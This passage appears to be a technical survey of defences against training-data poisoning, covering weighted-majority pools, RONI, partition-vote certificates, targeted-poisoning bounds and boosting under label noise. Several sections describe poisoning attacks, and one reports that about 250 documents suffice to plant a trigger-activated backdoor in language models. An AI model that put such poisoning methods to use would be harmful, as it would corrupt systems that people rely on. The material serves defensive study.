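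Some systems receive hardly any labels, such as the detector in Nelson's second case study, which learns from unlabelled network traffic and looks for attempts to overwhelm a network. By adding useless traffic that raised the average load by 10 per cent, an attacker could increase the share of missed attacks from 3.67 to 28 per cent. A detector based on more robust statistics missed about half as many. The two detectors would make a sensible pool, but the weights could favour the better one only if the operator later found out which traffic had been hostile.

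### There must be enough relevant trials

Under the larger Usenet attack, a pool can react quickly. Suppose seven of eight filters are poisoned, all eight start with equal weights, and β is 1/2. The clean filter outvotes the other seven after three disagreements. The poisoned filters wrongly block 18.5 per cent of all messages, so three disagreements take about 16 messages on average.

A focused attack gives the pool no such warning. If it has affected the same seven filters, they still handle ordinary mail as well as the clean one. When the rival company's bid arrives, they outvote the clean filter seven to one and the bid is blocked. This counts as one mistake, and the bound for a pool of eight with a perfect filter allows seven. The algorithm then reduces the weights of the seven filters, but the contract is already lost.

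If the attacker targets a different bid each month, the pool loses three bids before it follows the clean filter. If the clean filter is an old copy that has made ten more errors than the others on ordinary mail, the pool loses 13 bids. Additional ordinary mail does not help, because it contains no evidence about which filters will block the next bid.

Retraining causes a related problem, since a filter's record is based on its behavior before the latest update. Suppose one of two filters has made 20 fewer errors than the other, and the defender then retrains it on poisoned mail. If the retrained filter now makes 18.5 errors per 100 messages and the other makes none, the learner follows the retrained filter for about 108 more messages before the weights are equal. WML's floor on the weights would shorten this delay. The defender could also keep the old version and add the retrained filter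 as a new predictor.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

The Berkeley group's other defence tries to remove the poison before it reaches the filter. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact or RONI, tests every new training message:

1. Train one filter on a small set of messages and another on the same set plus the new message.
2. Compare their accuracy on a separate quiz set with known labels.
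3. Repeat this with several training and quiz sets and average the change.
4. Reject the message if it reduces accuracy much more than ordinary messages do.

In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. On average, each dictionary message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while an ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

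Barreno and colleagues then tested a refined version with training and quiz sets of 100 messages each. This version rejects a message if the change in accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the median for a sample of trusted mail. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter classified correctly when attack messages made up 1 per cent of an inbox of about 1,000. For the focused attacks, the percentages cover only the targeted messages.

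| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused attack, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused attack, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused attack, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed every dictionary message. Without an attack, it wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of messages, yet the share of spam the filter caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Against focused attacks, it removed only 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed them all. The quiz messages seldom resemble the target, so the filter's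 performance on them does not reveal the harm. The pool has the same weakness because it also relies on how filters perform on other messages.

RONI increased training time about a hundredfold in these experiments. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, and it needs a quiz set that the attacker has not poisoned. But unlike the pool, it can stop a dictionary attack before the filter has blocked any mail.

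Later work found further limits. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI and a version that checks the effect on known targets. RONI generally worked against indiscriminate attacks, but both versions missed most poisoned examples that individually did little measurable harm. An attacker can design examples to stay below the threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) objects that the second version requires the defender to know the attacker's target. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing too many samples and for not specifying how to choose the training subsets, a choice that affects how much poison it finds.

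A defender can combine the two methods by putting a RONI-trained filter in the pool. In the Usenet test, if "unsure" counts as a mistake, then on 1,000 messages, half of them spam, the ordinary filter would make about 270 mistakes and the RONI-trained filter about 90. With both in the pool, the fixed vote with β = 1/2 guarantees at most 219 mistakes, and the randomized vote at most 126 on average. Both limits are higher than the RONI-trained filter's own total. The pool helps if RONI rejects too many good examples, because the weights can then move back to the ordinary filter.

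### Tests since 2010

There is very little direct evidence about how well the pool defence works. Barreno and colleagues report experiments with RONI but none with the pool, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since. Nelson writes that online prediction, robust statistics and classifiers designed around a model of the attacker are not a complete solution by themselves.

Most later experiments on poisoned data streams concern other defences, and none of those described here tests whether weighting predictors by their past performance protects a learner. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attackers do much more damage if they take into account that the learner receives its examples one at a time, and left online defences to future work. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) examined four defences for a learner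 that adjusts a single model after each example, and found them highly effective on easy classification problems but less dependable on harder ones. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) tested programs that detect changes in a data stream, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studied certificates against attackers who adapt as learning proceeds.

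In the closest recent experiment, groups of models learn from the same stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned this stream by flipping randomly chosen labels. The table gives the accuracy of three ensembles, which each combine many decision trees, and two single trees.

| Learner | No labels flipped | 40% flipped |
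|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging (ensemble) | 89.8% | 19.1% |
| Streaming Random Patches (ensemble) | 93.6% | 28.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest (ensemble) | 94.2% | 83.9% |
| Hoeffding Tree (single) | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (single) | 94.2% | 94.2% |

The single trees had probably learned nothing useful, even though they look immune. If 94.2 per cent of the test cases belong to one class, a program that always names that class is right 94.2 per cent of the time. Its average precision, weighted by class size, is 0.942², or about 0.89, which matches the 0.888 that Nwokoye and colleagues report for both trees.

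The ensembles show that combining many models gives little protection if they all learn from the same poisoned stream. But randomly flipping 40 per cent of the labels does not destroy the information in them, since a weighted vote over fixed rules can still find the true rule. The drop to 19 per cent therefore came from how the models learned from the false labels.

Nwokoye and colleagues also tried a defence that adds a second, deliberately corrupted copy of each training batch. With this defence, Streaming Random Patches reached 90.6 per cent accuracy when every original label was flipped, but only 11.2 per cent when no original labels were flipped.

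## Splitting the training set and taking a vote

A defender can limit the influence of each poisoned example by dividing the training set into separate parts and training one predictor on each. The predictors then vote with equal weights. The margin of the vote gives a certificate, a proof that the prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training examples changed.

### One example reaches one part

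Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the following procedure.

1. Compute a number from each training example, using only the example itself. For an image, this can be the sum of its pixel values.
2. Divide the number by n and let the remainder decide which of n parts receives the example.
3. Train one predictor on each part.
4. Give a new instance to all n predictors and return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

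Step 1 assigns each example to a part using a number computed from the example itself, so inserting or removing an example changes only one part. If the defender instead assigned examples to the parts in turn, following their order in the file, one example inserted at the top would move every later example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same predictor. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the starting value of the random number generator.

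Suppose the winning label has a votes and its closest rival has b. Inserting or removing k examples changes at most k parts, and therefore at most k votes. The most harmful change moves a vote from the winner to the rival, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is at least a − b − 2k, so the prediction cannot change if the original lead is more than 2k. If the original lead is exactly 2k, the attacker can force a tie, and the prediction stays the same only if the fixed order for breaking ties favours the winner. No certificate can exceed n/2, because the lead is at most n votes.

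For example, suppose 50 filters vote 36 to 14 that a message is spam. The majority survives any ten insertions or removals, but an eleventh could produce a 25–25 tie. The certificate is therefore 11 if ties go to "spam" and 10 if they go to "legitimate".

Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, which may go into a different part. The same lead therefore protects against only five altered examples. An attacker who can change only labels affects only one part per example, if the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores the label.

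The certificate also holds if the training set is already poisoned. If an attacker inserted up to ten examples, removing them would restore the clean set, and the certificate covers those removals. The 50 filters therefore give the same answer they would give on clean data, even though nobody knows which examples are bad.

### A guarantee for each prediction

Unlike weighted majority, the partition vote keeps all weights equal, needs no feedback after training, and provides a separate guarantee for each prediction. It can therefore protect against a focused attack, such as the one on a rival company's bid, the first time the targeted message arrives.

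This protection requires many parts. Nelson's focused attack used 101 messages, so the vote on the bid would need a lead of more than 202. That takes at least 203 filters, and if 10,000 training messages were split among them, each filter would learn from only about 50.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on the MNIST digits (60,000 images), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

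| Data | Changes covered | Parts | Accuracy of one predictor | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and removals | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertions and removals | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and removals | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | Insertions and removals | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
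| MNIST | Flipped labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Flipped labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

Splitting the training set into more parts raises the limit of n/2 but leaves each predictor with fewer examples. Handwritten digits are easy enough that a vote of 3,000 predictors is correct on 93 per cent of the test set, even though each predictor is trained on about 20 images and is right half of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. The certificate for 50 parts covers only nine insertions into a training set of 50,000 images.

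The certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. All the predictors can then use features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and each needs only the labels in its own part. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi separated the digits 1 and 7 by sorting 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters and giving each predictor a single labelled image. The vote then picks the more common label in each cluster. It was right on 95.5 per cent of test images, and each of those answers would stay the same even if an attacker flipped 5,952 labels, or 45.8 per cent of the training set. This works because the two digits form separate clusters even without labels.

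### Getting more from the same vote

With many possible labels, a plain vote ignores useful information. A predictor's vote for "horse" does not affect a close contest between "cat" and "dog", even if the predictor scores one of them far above the other. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes, and in the second each predictor votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

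Suppose 22 of 50 predictors choose "cat", 16 choose "dog" and 12 choose other labels. The six-vote lead for "cat" can withstand any two changed votes. If ten of those 12 predictors prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round by 32 to 18, and reversing that result takes at least seven changes. An attacker could also try to change which labels reach the second round, so the certificate has to account for both kinds of attack. With only two possible labels, the second round is identical to the first.

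The plain certificate also assumes that flipping one label can change a predictor's vote to any label the attacker chooses. The method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips it would take to make each predictor vote for each label, then finds the fewest total flips that would overturn the result. If an attacker must change seven votes and each vote takes at least three flips, the certificate is 20 flips instead of 6.

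The main experiments used infinitely wide neural networks, for which the mathematics is tractable. With settings that strongly discourage the network from fitting individual examples, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. These comparisons hold the type of predictor fixed. Levine and Feizi's predictors reached 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, so ten parts have not beaten the best result with many parts.

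A single network trained on all the data did even better in some tests. On CIFAR-10, some of its predictions had certificates against up to 1,000 label flips, twice the maximum for a plain vote with 1,000 parts. Splitting can therefore provide a certificate for almost any learning program, but it may weaken one that is already hard to poison.

### Certificates for language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply the vote to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The models vote on the first token, add the winning token to the text, vote on the second, and so on. Changing any token changes the context for every token after it, so the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

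Researchers split a set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained a copy of a model on each part. The table shows how often the first token of an answer was certain to stay the same.

| Model | Plain vote, 5 changes | With run-off, 5 changes | Plain vote, 9 changes | With run-off, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 96.3% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 90.6% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
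| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

The run-off lengthens the certified passages, but they are still short. Against a single change, they averaged about eight tokens with the run-off and six without it. Against nine changes, none of the three models averaged more than 1.3 tokens.

Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot produce one particular harmful output. Suppose 50 models give 30 votes to one token, 16 to a second, four to a third and none to the harmful one. Changing eight votes is enough to put the second token ahead of the first. To make the harmful token win, the attacker must change at least 16 votes, taking 15 from the first token and one from the second.

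In the largest test, 500 copies of a small model learned to choose software tools, each training on a different 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote select a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without this training. But running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, while the original model took 0.3 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers of each copy made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median minimum number of changes fell to 163.

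The vote can also help where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, enough to contaminate practically all 20 parts. The most successful attack on a single model produced the attacker's intended output 48.9 per cent of the time, and the vote cut this to 5.7 per cent.

### What a certificate is worth against 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made the model write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest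 model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In later experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

A certificate that counts examples fits these results. If attackers need about the same number of documents however large the data set is, the defender can keep the same number of parts as the data grow, and each part gets larger. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and so at least 501 parts.

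This is still very demanding for a whole language model. The 13-billion-parameter models learned from about 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 parts would contain about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio that Souly and colleagues used, each predictor would have about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. Ghitu and Wicker avoid this problem by splitting only the fine-tuning data, but their certificates then don't cover poison in the original training text.

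Also, 250 documents were enough for one simple attack, and a determined attacker may be able to insert far more. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27 per cent of a typical training set. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is about 418,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. A certificate against that many would require splitting the training set into more than 800,000 parts.

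The vote may withstand much larger real attacks than its certificate guarantees. The proof allows for one document taking over a predictor, but 100 documents failed to do so in these experiments. If small models also needed about 250 documents each, an attacker would have to plant roughly 63,000 to control 251 of the 501 parts. Souly and colleagues tested no model that small, so this is only a rough guide. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive realistic safety training, although further training on clean text slowly weakened some of them.

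### The lowest error under a targeted attack

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) determines how well any learner can do if the attacker knows which instance the learner must label next. The attacker may replace a fraction p of the training examples, and some function in a known class gives every true label. The lowest achievable error is proportional to vp, where v is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of instances on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of labels.

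The error depends on v because the attacker can target a different weak point for each instance. Suppose ten senders each send 1 per cent of all mail, and any combination of them may be spammers. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the training set can reverse half of the labels for any one sender, which leaves the learner guessing about that sender. The attacker can do this to whichever sender's message is about to arrive, so 10 per cent of mail is vulnerable. If the attacker had to poison the data without knowing the next message, a deterministic rule could at best keep its error to about 2 per cent, however large v is.

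The error of a partition vote is within a constant factor of optimal. Hanneke and colleagues use about seven parts for every example the attacker may replace, so the attacker can corrupt at most about one part in seven. For the vote to be wrong, at least 5/14 of the predictors would have to err even when trained on clean data, since 1/7 + 5/14 = 1/2. Each part contains about 1/(7p) examples, and the best learners trained on that many clean examples have an average error of at most about 7pv. The chance that at least 5/14 of the predictors err on the same instance is therefore at most 7pv × 14/5, or about 20pv.

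The result is useful mainly when the poisoned share is tiny. At p = 1 per cent, each part has only 14 examples, and the bound is useless for any class with v above 2. At p = 0.01 per cent, each part has about 1,400 examples, and the bound for v = 10 is 2 per cent.

If no function in the class fits all the clean data, the guarantee becomes a constant times the best function's error rate plus a constant times vp. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for deterministic learners the first constant cannot be below 2. They leave open whether randomizing would help.

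### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A prediction can still be wrong even if it is certified not to change. For example, a filter that marks every message as legitimate has the largest possible certificate, because no training data can affect it. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify that the predicted label is correct, provided that the true function belongs to a known class and the attacker corrupted no more than a stated number of examples.

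Their learner makes two searches for each new instance. Among the functions that label the instance "spam", it finds the one with the fewest anomalies in the training set, and it does the same for "legitimate". It predicts the label with the smaller count. The certificate is the larger count minus one.

Suppose the best function that labels a message spam has 12 anomalies, and the best function that labels it legitimate has 40. If the attacker corrupted at most 39 examples, the true function has at most 39 anomalies. Every function that labels the message legitimate has at least 40, so the true function must label it spam. The learner can also infer that at least 12 examples are corrupt. Each altered example counts only once here because the training set is never split.

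No learner can certify more instances than this one without risking a false certificate. Suppose two functions disagree about the new instance and about at most 2k training instances. An attacker who corrupts k labels can split those training labels evenly between the two functions, so the learner cannot tell which is true.

The number of instances the learner can certify depends on the class and the data. Balcan and colleagues give the example of instances spread evenly through a nine-dimensional ball, with a flat boundary between the two labels. If 1 per cent of a large training set is poisoned, the learner can certify more than 80 per cent of these instances.

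The stronger guarantee assumes that a known class of functions contains the right answers, which the partition vote does not require. For e-mail or photographs, nobody can specify a manageable class that is sure to contain them. If the class is too small, a certified label may be false. If it is very large, some function with few anomalies will usually support each label, and the certificates will be small. The searches can also be computationally intractable, although Balcan and colleagues give an efficient method for flat boundaries when the instances follow certain smooth distributions and the examples the attacker may replace are chosen at random.

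### Added examples with correct labels

Voting can itself do harm when an attacker adds correctly labeled examples, as in the dictionary attacks on SpamBayes. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study an attacker who sees s clean examples and then adds more. They measure the learner's error on new instances from the original source.

On clean data, the best learners have an average error proportional to v/s. Several of them take a majority vote among predictors trained on large portions of the data. Larsen and colleagues construct problems in which a few added examples raise the error of such a vote to at least a constant times (v/s) log(s/v). Six added examples are enough when the vote is among three predictors, each trained on a third of the data.

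In this construction, the attacker adds copies of a single example that identifies which instances happen to be missing from the clean data. A predictor whose portion of the data contains a copy chooses a function that fits all its examples but errs on exactly those missing instances. Most portions contain a copy, so most predictors make the same errors and the vote cannot correct them. The proof also works for a more natural learning program that picks at random among all the functions that fit its examples.

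A function that fits all the examples also fits the clean ones, so a learner that outputs any such function from the class keeps its error below a constant times (v/s) log(s/v), no matter how many correctly labelled examples the attacker adds. With 10,000 clean examples and v = 10, the logarithm is about 7. If the attacker cannot see the clean data, a different kind of learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, still achieves the optimal rate. It is not known whether any learner can achieve that rate when the attacker sees the clean data.

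None of this contradicts the partition certificate. For disjoint parts, the result requires about two added examples per part, or about 100 for 50 parts, far more than any certificate from 50 votes could cover. The construction also uses identical copies, which Levine and Feizi's rule would put in a single part. But a certificate for k insertions applies whether their labels are true or false, so a defender has to count correctly labelled additions too.

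### Weighting the predictors after the split

A defender who receives trusted labels after training can combine the partition with weighted majority. As an illustration, suppose the attacker has poisoned ten of 50 parts and each of the 40 clean predictors makes at most m mistakes. With β = 1/2, the bound for several good predictors gives

M ≤ 2.41(log2(50/40) + m) ≈ 0.8 + 2.41m.

An equal vote has a similar limit on mistakes in this case. Even if all ten poisoned predictors are wrong, the vote can fail only when at least 15 clean ones are wrong too. The clean predictors make at most 40m errors in total, so the vote makes at most 40m/15 mistakes, or about 2.67m. Weighting gains an advantage when the attacker reaches more parts.

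| Poisoned parts out of 50 | Limit for the equal vote | Limit for weighted majority, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67m | 0.8 + 2.41m |
| 20 | 6m | 1.8 + 2.41m |
| 24 | 26m | 2.3 + 2.41m |
| 40 | none | 5.6 + 2.41m |

With 40 poisoned parts, the attacker wins every equal vote, while the weighted learner soon follows the ten clean predictors.

However, weighting removes the guarantee for individual predictions. Suppose one poisoned predictor has made no mistakes so far and the other 49 have made six each. Their combined weight is 49/64, less than the poisoned predictor's weight of 1, so it alone decides the next prediction. An attacker who has made it fail on one particular message needs to control only one part of the training set. With an equal vote, the attacker would need to control at least 25 parts if the clean predictors agree.

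The defender can compute both votes from the same 50 predictions and ask a person to check any message where the votes differ. The defender can also use the person's answer as a trusted label for updating the weights.

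## Reweighting examples and their sources

A learner can apply the multiplicative update to training examples instead of predictors. If it lowers the weight of examples whose labels differ from its current rule's predictions, false labels tend to lose influence. If it lowers the weight of examples whose labels match those predictions, false labels gain influence, because good rules' predictions keep differing from them.

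### From Hedge to AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm, which divides a stake among n strategies, extends the randomized vote to any losses between 0 and 1. It multiplies each strategy's weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the strategy's loss in that round, and the same bound holds with total loss in place of mistakes. If the learner knows that the best strategy will lose at most L, it can choose β so that its own loss exceeds the best strategy's by at most √(2L ln n) + ln n. For 1,024 strategies and L = 1,000, this limit is about 125.

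Freund and Schapire then used Hedge for boosting, which combines many rules that are each slightly better than guessing into one accurate rule. In their algorithm, AdaBoost, the training examples take the place of Hedge's strategies, and an example incurs a loss when the current rule classifies it correctly.

1. Give every training example a weight of 1.
2. Find a simple rule with a low weighted error ε, the share of the total weight on examples whose recorded labels the rule gets wrong.
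3. Set β to ε/(1 − ε) and multiply the weight of every example the rule got right by β. Leave the other weights alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, then let the rules vote, each with a voting weight of log(1/β).

After step 3, the examples that the last rule got wrong hold exactly half the total weight. Under these new weights, that rule does no better than random guessing, so the next round has to find a different one.

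If every rule has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − g, the final vote's error on the training set after T rounds is at most e^(−2g²T). For rules with a weighted error of 40 per cent, 250 rounds bring this limit below 0.7 per cent. But this error is counted against the recorded labels, so a vote with no training error has reproduced every false label.

Suppose there are ten messages and three rules. Rule A is wrong about message 1, rule B about message 2 and rule C about message 3, and all three are right about the other seven. A simple majority of the three is therefore right about all ten. But the recorded label of message 10 is false, so every rule appears to get it wrong.

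| Round | Rule | Disagrees with the record on | Weighted error | β | Message 10's share of the weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 and 10 | 20% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | B | 2 and 10 | 31% | 0.45 | 40% |
| 3 | C | 3 and 10 | 45% | 0.80 | 45% |

Message 10 started with 10 per cent of the weight. After three rounds, none of the rules has a weighted error below one half, so boosting stops. With natural logarithms, the voting weights are 1.39 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.22 for C. Rule A has more weight than the other two combined, so the final vote misclassifies message 1 because of a false label on another message.

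If the label had been correct, the voting weights would have been 2.20, 2.83 and 3.50. Any two rules would then outvote the third, and the final vote would be correct for all ten messages.

### Boosting under random label noise

Later boosting algorithms used less extreme weights than AdaBoost, partly to cope better with noise. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that less extreme weights are not enough. Many boosters choose their voting weights to minimise a total loss over the examples. Each example's loss depends on its score, the sum of the votes for its recorded label minus the votes against. In a convex booster, the loss falls as the score rises, at a rate that never increases. AdaBoost's loss is e^(−score).

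The theorem covers every such booster, under mild conditions, and every rate of random noise between zero and one half. For each booster and noise rate, there is a data set that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels, but on which it gets half of the examples wrong once noise flips some labels. Neither stopping early nor fixing a limit on the voting weights in advance prevents this failure.

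The data set needs only four examples, all with the true label "yes". The booster combines two base rules, each of which outputs a number instead of a yes or no. For AdaBoost's loss function and 10 per cent noise, the two rules' outputs on the four examples can be the pairs (1, 0), (0.01, 0.05) and two copies of (0.01, −0.01). The first number is positive in every pair, so the first rule alone classifies all four examples correctly.

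Noise gives that solution a high loss. To score well on the three examples with small numbers, the first rule would need a very large voting weight, which would also give (1, 0) an enormous score and its falsely labelled copies an enormous loss. The booster therefore keeps the first rule's weight small and fits the small examples with the second rule instead, which helps (0.01, 0.05) more than it hurts the two copies of (0.01, −0.01). The total loss is lowest when the first rule has a weight of about 1.1 and the second about 10.4, and these weights misclassify both copies.

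Long and Servedio also ran three boosters for 100 rounds on 100 larger data sets with 10 per cent noise. The average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 per cent for LogitBoost and 27 per cent for MadaBoost, although the true rule disagrees with only about 10 per cent of the labels.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the fault lies in the kind of rule the booster builds, a weighted sum compared with zero. The paper presents a convex booster that can build either weighted sums or decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, it can fail with weighted sums but learns the correct answers with trees, whatever the noise rate. Trees succeed because they can treat each distinct example separately, and most of the labels on each are true. However, the paper assumes that the training data cover every possible example. On ordinary data, where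 most examples appear only once, a tree that isolated each one would memorise the false labels.

Some boosters are not convex, so the theorem does not apply to them. BrownBoost eventually reduces the weight of examples that its rules keep getting badly wrong, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) presents experimental evidence that this works. Long and Servedio also point to boosters that send examples down different branches and provably tolerate any rate of random noise below one half.

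### Capping the weights

Another approach raises the weights of misclassified examples, as AdaBoost does, but limits how high a weight can rise. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, illustrates this with a simple learning program that still works if up to 10 per cent of its examples are corrupt. Suppose an adversary controls 1 per cent of m training examples. If boosting can give each example up to 20/m of the total weight, the corrupt examples may reach 20 per cent of that weight and the program may fail. Capping each example's share at 10/m keeps the corrupt examples within the 10 per cent the program can tolerate.

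Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, never gives an example more than 1/(κm) of the total weight, where m is the number of examples and κ is the target error on the training set. With 1,000 examples and a target of 5 per cent, the cap is 2 per cent. An example gets a raw weight of 1 if the rules so far score below a chosen level on it, and less otherwise. The algorithm stops when the raw weights add up to less than κm.

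The cap makes training slower. To reach a 5 per cent error target with simple rules that are wrong 40 per cent of the time, SmoothBoost needs at most about 4,200 rounds and AdaBoost at most about 150.

Servedio proves that SmoothBoost can learn rules that compare a weighted sum of attributes with zero, even under some malicious noise, where an adversary replaces randomly selected examples. The tolerable noise rate is proportional to the target error multiplied by the margin, which measures how far the clean examples stay from the boundary. The constant in the proof is small, so with a target error of 5 per cent and a margin of one tenth of the maximum, the guarantee holds only up to a noise rate of about 0.016 per cent. Kearns and Li's upper limit for any learner with that target error is 4.8 per cent.

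The cap cannot be much tighter, because Servedio shows that a booster with a cap 64 times lower could learn at noise rates where Kearns and Li proved that learning is impossible.

Long and Servedio's theorem applies to MadaBoost even though MadaBoost also caps its weights. This is consistent with the noise tolerance of smooth boosters, because that tolerance depends on the margin. For a given noise rate, Long and Servedio can choose examples with a margin so small that the rate exceeds what the booster can tolerate.

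### Lowering the weight of examples with high loss

Bar and colleagues apply the update in the opposite direction when training neural networks. Their method, multiplicative reweighting, treats each training example as a predictor and gives it less weight the worse the network fits it.

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Train the network for one pass through the data, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
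3. Calculate every example's loss under the updated network and add it to that example's running total, L.
4. Set each weight to e^(−sL), rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

In most experiments the step size s was 0.01, so one unit of loss reduced a weight by about 1 per cent. Suppose that over 100 passes a correctly labelled example has an average loss of 0.5 and a mislabelled one has an average loss of 3. The mislabelled example's weight is then e^(−2.5) times the other's, or about 8 per cent of it. The method relies on neural networks tending to learn the correctly labelled examples before they memorise the false labels.

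The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| False labels in the training set | Ordinary training, 20% false | Reweighted, 20% false | Ordinary training, 40% false | Reweighted, 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 94.0% | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| Random, CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Swapped between related classes | 86.9% | 88.9% | 78.1% | 78.5% |
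| Dependent on the image's content | 68.3% | 69.5% | 50.5% | 52.3% |

Reweighting works best on random label errors in CIFAR-10. When all the labels in that dataset were clean, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The gains are much smaller when the errors follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern, and its loss on the false labels then falls as it would on true ones.

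Reweighting also gave a small gain on real labelling errors. On Clothing1M, a million product images with labels taken from keywords, accuracy rose from 68.9 to 70.7 per cent. The method can be combined with other defences. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent noise, training on blended pairs of images with softened labels reached 59.6 per cent, and adding reweighting raised this to 69.9 per cent. DivideMix, which trains two networks, was more accurate on CIFAR-10 but took 442 minutes, compared with 61 for reweighting.

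The guarantee for weighted majority provides little assurance about this method. If training examples are the predictors, the "best predictor" is the example that is easiest to fit, and a network could match it while learning nothing else. Bar and colleagues prove that training converges, but acknowledge that all the weight could end up on one example. They therefore include an optional cap on the weights, though they did not need it in their experiments.

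They also prove a benefit in a very simple case, where each instance is either +1 or −1, the same as its true label. If 40 per cent of the labels are false, the probability the model assigns to the correct label levels off at 60 per cent with ordinary training and approaches 100 per cent with reweighting. Both versions classify every instance correctly, so the proof shows only a gain in confidence.

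An attacker can also exploit the reliance on loss. If most of the recorded labels for one sender's mail are false, a network will tend to fit those labels, and the update will suppress the true ones. Reweighting is unlikely to stop SpamBayes-style dictionary attacks, because the attack messages have correct labels that are easy to fit.

### Rare examples with correct labels

The update uses only the loss, so it cannot distinguish a false label from a true label on an unusual example. If a correctly labelled photograph of a rare animal has an average loss of 3, its weight also falls to 8 per cent of a typical example's. Bar and colleagues warn of this danger for classes with few examples.

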